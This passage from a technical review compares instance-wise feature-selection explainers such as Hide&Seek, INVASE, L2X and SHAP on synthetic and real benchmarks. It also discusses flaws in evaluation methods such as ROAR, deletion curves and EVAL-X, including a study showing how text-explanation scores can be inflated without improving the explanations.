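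| Hide&Seek | Mixing with random draws hides the mask | Replaced values are impossible to recognise, for a fixed subset with binary masks and conditional draws | The selector can use dropped values, and the practical version meets none of these conditions |
| SUWR | The selector reads only features it will show | The mask reveals nothing beyond the kept values | Explanations can include features that turned out not to matter |

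Only SUWR's guarantee covers the masks a user receives, regardless of how training went. SUWR therefore suits a user who wants to be sure that nothing outside the explanation influenced the prediction. But the guarantee applies to SUWR's own predictor. To explain an existing network, the user would have to train SUWR on that network's outputs, and the network may still have used the hidden features.

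The ban on looking ahead also rules out choosing features after reading the whole input, which users may want. A doctor who summarises a patient's record reads all of it and then mentions the few findings that matter. The choice reveals something about the findings left out, but the summary is more useful because the doctor read everything. REAL-X and Hide&Seek can select features in this way. Their masks are reasonable summaries of what mattered in an instance, as long as the reader doesn't assume that the dropped features had no effect on the selection.

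None of these guarantees ensures that the explained network uses the selected features. If two columns are identical, a separately trained predictor can do equally well with either, so the selector can choose one that the network ignores. LEX can avoid this by running the explained network itself, but only if the imputer sometimes produces instances in which the two columns differ. The argument for Hide&Seek's guarantee requires conditional draws, which always keep the two columns identical.

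## Which explainers find the right features in tests

A selector can keep the wrong features even if it doesn't encode the prediction in its choice of features. Artificial data can reveal such mistakes because the relevant features are known. On real data, where they are unknown, researchers usually remove some features and measure how a network's predictions change.

### Six explainers on the same data

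In 2026 Ellinson and colleagues compared their own method, Hide&Seek, with five other instance-wise explainers. Hide&Seek replaces the values of dropped features with random draws. The tests used Syn1 to Syn6, the artificial data sets from the INVASE paper, in which the label depends on two to five of 11 features. The table gives the median TPR and FDR over 20 runs, in percent. The run times cover training on 10,000 instances and explaining 10,000 more.

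| Data set | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X | SHAP | LIME | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 9 | 64 / 36 | 19 / 81 | 30 / 70 |
| Syn2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 4 | 95 / 5 | 100 / 0 | 75 / 25 |
| Syn3 | 99 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 82 / 1 | 92 / 8 | 96 / 4 | 43 / 57 |
| Syn4 | 99 / 4 | 90 / 4 | 98 / 15 | 72 / 38 | 54 / 51 | 44 / 65 |
| Syn5 | 97 / 3 | 83 / 1 | 88 / 9 | 74 / 38 | 50 / 54 | 53 / 57 |
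| Syn6 | 98 / 4 | 90 / 9 | 91 / 4 | 72 / 28 | 51 / 49 | 53 / 47 |
| Run time | 5 s | 79 min | 76 s | 2 s | 11 min | 3 s |

Hide&Seek has or ties for the highest TPR on all six data sets. On Syn4 to Syn6, where the sign of $X_{11}$ determines which other features matter, the three methods that choose the number of features themselves beat the three that don't. On these sets, SHAP does only somewhat better than a random forest that returns one list of features for the whole data set. The forest's TPR is 67% on Syn4 and Syn5 and 60% on Syn6.

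INVASE's lower TPRs on the switch data come from dropping the switch. Training on a million instances, a hundred times more data, didn't fix this, and INVASE scored 90%, 84% and 90%. This fits the argument that the objective causes the omission, rather than a shortage of data.

SHAP won't run in two seconds on deep networks. Ellinson and colleagues used it with XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees for which SHAP has a special fast algorithm. They chose this combination because it found more of the right features than the slower general version of SHAP.

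They also found that the formula for Syn3 in the INVASE paper has $\sin(2X_7)$, while the code released with it has $\sin(0.2X_7)$. The L2X paper and code differ in the same way. Over the usual range of $X_7$, the version in the code is almost a straight line, so Syn3 is less nonlinear than the published formula suggests. Ellinson and colleagues used the version in the code.

### Correlated credit data

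Features in these six sets are independent, which is rare in practice, so Ellinson and colleagues took real features from 30,000 credit card customers and generated labels with the same six formulas. Most of the ten ordinary features are highly correlated bills and payments from consecutive months, and the customer's age is the switch. The table gives TPR and FDR for the three selectors they tested, again as medians over 20 runs.

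| Formula | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 22 |
| Syn2 | 67 / 26 | 100 / 0 | 49 / 13 |
| Syn3 | 100 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 63 / 11 |
| Syn4 | 87 / 34 | 58 / 31 | 63 / 35 |
| Syn5 | 96 / 28 | 80 / 28 | 79 / 41 |
| Syn6 | 87 / 39 | 73 / 31 | 48 / 38 |

INVASE clearly performs best on Syn2, where the label depends on four consecutive monthly bills. It found all four and nothing else, while Hide&Seek found two thirds of them. But Hide&Seek predicted the labels better (AUROC 0.885 versus 0.863). When one bill is nearly the same as another, the label can be predicted well without it, so accurate predictions are only weak evidence that all the relevant features were selected.

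On Syn4 to Syn6 the order reverses, and Hide&Seek finds many more of the relevant features than INVASE, though about a third of the features it keeps are irrelevant. The two methods were practically tied at predicting which customers really defaulted, at 0.770 and 0.771. This experiment included no graded method, so it can't show whether correlation hurts masks more than scores.

A test on Californian housing data included SHAP and LIME, which give graded scores. The label depended on longitude and two other features, with a different pair for each of three parts of the state, so each instance had three relevant features out of seven. Hide&Seek found 97% of the relevant features, INVASE 84%, REAL-X 79%, SHAP 74%, LIME 56% and L2X 52%. Choosing three features at random would find 43% on average.

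### What the scoring rewards

SHAP and LIME rank features and L2X needs a preset number, so Ellinson and colleagues had to set how many features all three would keep. They used two for Syn1, four for Syn2 and Syn3, and five for Syn4 to Syn6. These numbers are right for Syn1, Syn2, Syn3 and Syn6, which gives the three methods information they wouldn't have in practice. In Syn4 and Syn5, half of the instances have only three relevant features, so five is too many for them. Ellinson and colleagues therefore repeated those two tests keeping fewer features. The table compares the Syn4 results with what a perfect ranking and a random choice would score.

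| Features kept | Perfect ranking | Random choice | SHAP | LIME | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 / 0 | 27 / 64 | 46 / 34 | 30 / 50 | 27 / 65 |
| 4 | 90 / 13 | 36 / 64 | 60 / 35 | 40 / 50 | 36 / 65 |
| 5 | 100 / 20 | 45 / 64 | 72 / 38 | 54 / 51 | 44 / 65 |

The cutoff explains only part of SHAP's errors. When three features are kept, a perfect ranking would select no irrelevant ones, but a third of SHAP's choices were irrelevant.

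A more serious problem is that the answer key lists the features that determine the labels in the data, but SHAP scores the features a model relies on. If XGBoost learned to rely on an irrelevant feature, SHAP should give that feature a high score, and the test counts this as an error. This appears to have happened on Syn1, where SHAP's TPR rose from 64% to 98% when XGBoost trained on a million instances instead of 10,000, with no change to SHAP itself. The selectors don't have this problem because they learn from the labels directly.

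The answer key also marks each feature as either relevant or irrelevant. In Syn1, where the label depends on $X_1X_2$, both features count as relevant for every instance. But if $X_1 = 0.01$ and $X_2 = 1$, their product shifts the probability of the label by only a quarter of a percentage point. A graded method should give both features scores close to zero, so a small error in the model can push a third feature's score above theirs, while a selector that has learned to keep $X_1$ and $X_2$ every time gets a perfect score.

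The signs of the scores don't affect the results, and their magnitudes matter only for selecting features. Scores of (5, 0.1) and (0.1, −5) for the two relevant features would give the same TPR and FDR, as long as every other score was smaller in magnitude. The test therefore measures how well graded scores work as a keep-or-drop mask, but not how well they show the strength and direction of each feature's effect.

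SHAP identified the switch feature, $X_{11}$, more often than L2X and INVASE did. In single runs with independent features, SHAP ranked it among the top five in 81% of instances, while L2X and INVASE each kept it in fewer than 60%. LIME's rate was 18%. SHAP's rate rose to 97% as the correlation between features increased to 0.9. SHAP does not train a predictor that could learn to predict without the switch feature.

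The tests also favored INVASE because Ellinson and colleagues used the penalty weight from the original INVASE paper, 0.1, which suits these data sets. A user who didn't already know the right features would choose the weight that gave the best predictions. Here that would have been 0.45 or 0.95, and INVASE would have found fewer of the right features.

With 100 features, INVASE's F1 score on Syn1 depended heavily on the choice of weight. F1 combines TPR and FDR into one number and equals 100 for a perfect selection. INVASE scored 0 with the weight that looked best during tuning and 100 with half that weight. On Syn6 it scored 84 or 85, higher than Hide&Seek's 70 and SHAP's 72, so Hide&Seek was not the best method on every dataset.

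### Why L2X went from first place to 30%

When Chen and colleagues introduced L2X in 2018, it tied for first on their XOR data. Yoon and colleagues tested L2X against INVASE and measured a true positive rate of 100% on Syn1, which uses the same product of two features. In the 2026 comparison, L2X found 30% of the relevant features on Syn1, where a random choice would find 18%. On Syn4, it matched a random choice at every budget.

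The first and last of these tests differ in several ways:

| | 2018 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 | 11 |
| Training target for L2X | Output probabilities of a trained network | Not stated; the paper names an explained model only for SHAP and LIME |
| Training instances | Not stated | 10,000 |
| Hidden layers | Selector 2, predictor 3, all 200 units wide | Selector 2 (100 units), predictor 2 (200 units) |
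| Measure | Median rank of the relevant features | TPR and FDR |

The change of measure can't be the main reason. If L2X ranks both XOR features in the top two, their median rank is 1.5 and the TPR is 100%. If either feature falls out of the top two, the median rank is at least 2. A TPR of 30% means this happened in at least 70% of instances, which would also have looked bad under the median-rank measure used in 2018.

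The training target could matter a good deal, because L2X needs more instances to learn the same rule from labels than from a network's output probabilities. Suppose the product $X_1X_2$ gives one class a probability of 0.62. A network that has learned the rule outputs this probability, while a label shows only which class occurred.

Whether L2X or SHAP is better at finding features depends on how much data they get. With 10,000 instances, SHAP was far ahead on Syn4 to Syn6. In a single run on a million instances, L2X's TPR on those three datasets rose to 83%, 90% and 91%, ahead of SHAP's 70%, 73% and 76%. L2X also scored 100% TPR and 0% FDR on Syn1 in that run.

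But data can't fully explain the difference either, because Yoon and colleagues also trained on 10,000 instances. In later tests of selectors without leakage, Oosterhuis and colleagues found a TPR of 79.2% for L2X on Syn4, almost the same as Yoon's 79.5% and far above 44%. Some detail of training must explain the rest. Ellinson and colleagues give the number of training passes for Hide&Seek, INVASE and REAL-X but not for L2X.

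The breast cancer experiment, which covered 100 genes in 572 patients, also suggests that L2X learned very little. Hide&Seek, INVASE, REAL-X and SHAP all ranked ESR1 and CCNB2 as the top two genes, and earlier research links both to the disease. Neither was in L2X's top ten, and L2X selected those ten at nearly equal rates, between 58% and 64%. The 2026 figures for L2X probably reflect a failed training run rather than the limit of what a fixed budget allows.

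### Few relevant features among many decoys

In *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024) tested methods on data with a few relevant features hidden among many irrelevant ones. They didn't include L2X or INVASE, and they judged one feature ranking for the whole data set. For graded methods, they averaged the absolute scores over all instances, which discards the signs and any differences between instances. The results still bear on instance-wise explanations because they show how much an explainer's results depend on the model it explains.

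In the two simplest data sets, two features determine the class. In RING, the points of one class form a ring, so each feature gives some information by itself. In XOR, the two features are informative only in combination. Passemiers and colleagues used 1,000 instances and increased the total number of features from 2 to 2,048. The table gives the share of the two relevant features that each method ranked in the top two places, averaged over all these feature counts. A random ranking would score about 18%.

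| Method | Type | RING | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Scores for a neural network | 30.3% | 56.8% |
| Shapley value sampling | Scores for a neural network | 33.3% | 55.3% |
| TreeSHAP | Scores for a random forest | 100% | 40.2% |
| LassoNet | Selection during training | 34.8% | 81.8% |
| Concrete autoencoder | Selection during training | 19.7% | 22.7% |
| FSNet | Selection during training | 20.5% | 18.2% |

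Ten methods that scored features for the same kind of neural network performed almost equally, finding 29.5% to 34.1% of the relevant features on RING and 55.3% to 57.6% on XOR. Changing the model made a far larger difference. Shapley values identified a third of the relevant RING features for a neural network and all of them for a random forest.

The neural networks had not learned the task. With more than 32 features, their predictions on RING were close to chance. Passemiers and colleagues also trained a network on 64 features that had nothing to do with the labels, and it memorised all 1,000 instances. Importance scores can describe such a network correctly and still miss the features that matter in the data.

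Methods that select features during training are no more reliable. The concrete autoencoder and FSNet use Gumbel noise to choose features, as L2X does, and both performed close to chance. LassoNet, which ties each feature's weights to a penalised linear term, did best on XOR, and its internal cross-validation kept it from memorising meaningless features. But on a data set that combined RING and XOR, LassoNet found 44.6% of the relevant features, compared with 81.7% for TreeSHAP.

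Passemiers and colleagues warn that the results may depend on their data sets and on network settings that they didn't tune for each task. When they tuned the settings, using 12 hours of computing per data set, the networks still predicted RING and XOR poorly when there were many decoys.

### Selecting features for search results

*Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (Lyu, Roy and colleagues, 2024) includes L2X and INVASE among the methods it tests. The task is to put documents in the best order for a search query, using features that describe each document and how well it matches the query. Nobody knows which features are relevant, so Lyu and colleagues judged each method by the quality of the resulting order. They measured this with NDCG@10, which scores the first ten results, gives more weight to higher places and equals 100% for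 an ideal order.

The table shows this measure, with the number of features kept in brackets. Global L2X, a variant by Lyu and colleagues, keeps the same features for every document.

| Method | MQ2008 | Web30k | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, all features | 80.2% (46) | 47.7% (136) | 76.9% (699) |
| L2X | 78.7% (4) | 39.7% (13) | 73.2% (6) |
| Global L2X | 79.1% (4) | 44.4% (13) | 74.0% (6) |
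| INVASE | 77.5% (5) | 22.1% (0) | 57.8% (0) |
| TabNet | 78.2% (7) | 49.2% (8) | 77.7% (6) |

INVASE kept no features at all on the two larger data sets, even after an extensive search for good settings. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to great uncertainty in its selections. L2X kept its fixed number of features, but it did worse than the variant that shows the same features for every document. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a global list may generalise better to new data.

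TabNet's eight features gave a better order than all 136, but this may not be due to the features alone. Oosterhuis and colleagues had shown that TabNet can pass information through its choice of features, and we can't tell from ranking quality whether it did so here. TabNet also uses its own network architecture, which may suit the task better than the standard one.

In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues kept only a fixed set of features in the test documents, the ones each method had selected most often in training. TabNet and the other instance-wise methods lost their lead, and the global methods did best. This gives some reason to doubt the instance-wise methods' earlier advantage. An instance-wise selector needs the full document to select features, so its success depends on features that its explanation doesn't show.

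### Deleting features, with and without retraining

A common test for graded scores deletes the highest-ranked features first, reruns the network after each deletion and plots how fast its output or accuracy falls. A steep *deletion curve* is supposed to mean the ranking is good. The test doesn't require knowing in advance which features matter, and it uses the network the user wants to understand.

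Its weakness is that any deletion produces unusual inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters on ImageNet photographs. Their network classified 76.68% of complete images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a new network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information, and the original network had failed because it had never seen images like these.

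Hooker and colleagues proposed *ROAR* ("remove and retrain"), which deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a network from scratch and measures its accuracy. They tested five deletion levels from 10% to 90% and trained five networks for each level and explanation method.

A test on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative, shows the advantage of retraining. Hooker and colleagues deliberately ranked the informative features last, then deleted features in ranked order. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained.

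By this standard, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than a random ranking on three image data sets. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better. Both add noise to the image 15 times and compute scores for each noisy copy. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared scores, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores. Both steps remove the signs, so ROAR can't be said to reward graded scores for having signs, which keep-or-drop masks lack.

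Retraining also changes what the test measures. In the earlier example of a feature and its copy, a deletion test identifies the one the network uses, but a retrained network can switch to whichever one is left. Its accuracy stays at 100% either way, so ROAR can't distinguish the right ranking from the wrong one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed.

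They also warn against applying ROAR directly to a model that ignores some inputs by design, because the retrained network could start using those inputs. They recommend masking those inputs beforehand.

A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the deletions. If an explainer marks exactly the strokes of a handwritten 3, deleting them leaves a grey area in the shape of a 3, which the retrained network can learn to recognize. Accuracy hardly drops, so a perfect explanation scores poorly. Jethani and colleagues raise a similar objection to retraining on the kept features.

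*Saliency Methods are Encoders (2024)* concludes, from retraining models on inputs masked according to graded scores, that the scores themselves can encode information about the class. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain (2023)* reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR and the related test ROAD, and recommends more caution in using them to compare explainers.

### Raising the score without improving the explanation

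Benchmarks for text often use two versions of the deletion test. *Comprehensiveness* is how much the network's confidence falls when the explanation's words are removed. *Sufficiency*, in the form used here, is its confidence given only those words minus its confidence given the full text. Higher values are better for both, and their sum can't exceed 1.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows how to raise both scores without changing any explanations. A second network first classifies each input as a complete review, an explanation alone, or a review with its explanation removed. Complete reviews go to the original network as usual. The system outputs full confidence in the predicted class for an explanation alone and zero confidence in that class for a review with its explanation removed. The table shows the effect on film reviews when the explanation is the top 10%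 of words.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, before → after | Sum of both measures, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.07 → 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.18 → 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.05 → 0.77 |

The network's performance on complete reviews stayed the same, but randomly chosen words now scored twice as high as LIME had on the original network. Few developers would manipulate a network this way, but the result shows that both measures depend on how a network handles partial reviews, which may have little to do with how it handles complete ones.

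EVAL-X is harder to manipulate in this way because it uses a separate predictor. The same researchers instead built explanations that ignore how the explained network works. They used only the network's predicted class and picked the words in each review that were most typical of that class in the training data. EVAL-X classified 83.7% of the reviews correctly from ten words and 92.4% from 100 words, while the network classified 92.5% correctly from the full reviews. The researchers would have counted a fall of more than 10% as a sign of encoding, so both explanations passed.

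EVAL-X isn't wrong about these words, since they do predict the class, but a high score can't show that the explained network used them.

In the one-word version, EVAL-X was right only 61.5% of the time, but someone who knew the rule for choosing words could recover the network's prediction every time from the choice itself. This meets Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding, and their STRIPE-X score adds an encoding penalty to EVAL-X.

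The user has to set the size of that penalty. In the example with three coin tosses, an explanation that encodes the switch $c$ scores 0.24 bits better under EVAL-X than one that always keeps $a$, so STRIPE-X ranks the non-encoding explanation first only if the penalty is larger than 0.24 bits.

### Matching the test to the explanation

Selecting a subset of features implies that their values are enough to determine the network's output. EVAL-X can test this if researchers train it on the network's outputs instead of the true labels, and a penalty for encoding makes the test stricter. When researchers know which features the network uses, they can also use TPR and FDR to check for missing or unnecessary features.

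Deletion curves suit rankings, but they ignore the size of each score. A better test for scores removes random groups of features and compares the sum of their scores with the actual change in the output. For $5x_1 + x_2 - 4x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), the scores are 5, 1 and −4. The scores of $x_1$ and $x_3$ sum to 1, and removing both features does lower the output by 1. A mask that keeps only $x_2$ gives no estimate of the size of the change. For $x_1x_2 + x_3$ at the same instance, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is ½, but removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 1, so the test would also expose interactions that the scores can't express.

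None of the comparisons above gave every explainer the same network and tested both kinds of claim. An experiment that did so could work as follows:

1. Build pairs of networks that agree on all real instances but use different features, so that the researchers know which features each network uses.
2. Give every explainer the same network and the same instances, with the network's outputs as the target. Repeat the training with several amounts of data and many random starts, since L2X's TPR on Syn1 ranged from 30% to 100%. Choose penalty weights without the answer key.
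3. Let each selector decide how many features to keep for an instance, and cut the graded ranking at the same number. Compare both lists with the features that the network uses.
4. Alter the inputs with a removal rule that no explainer saw in training. Check whether the output survives when only the selected features remain, and whether the scores predict the direction and size of each change.

The third step compares masks and scores on equal terms, while the fourth tests each kind of explanation separately on what it is meant to show. Reporting the two steps separately would reveal scores that rank features well but are the wrong size. It would also keep accurate scores from being rated below a mask only because someone chose the wrong cutoff.
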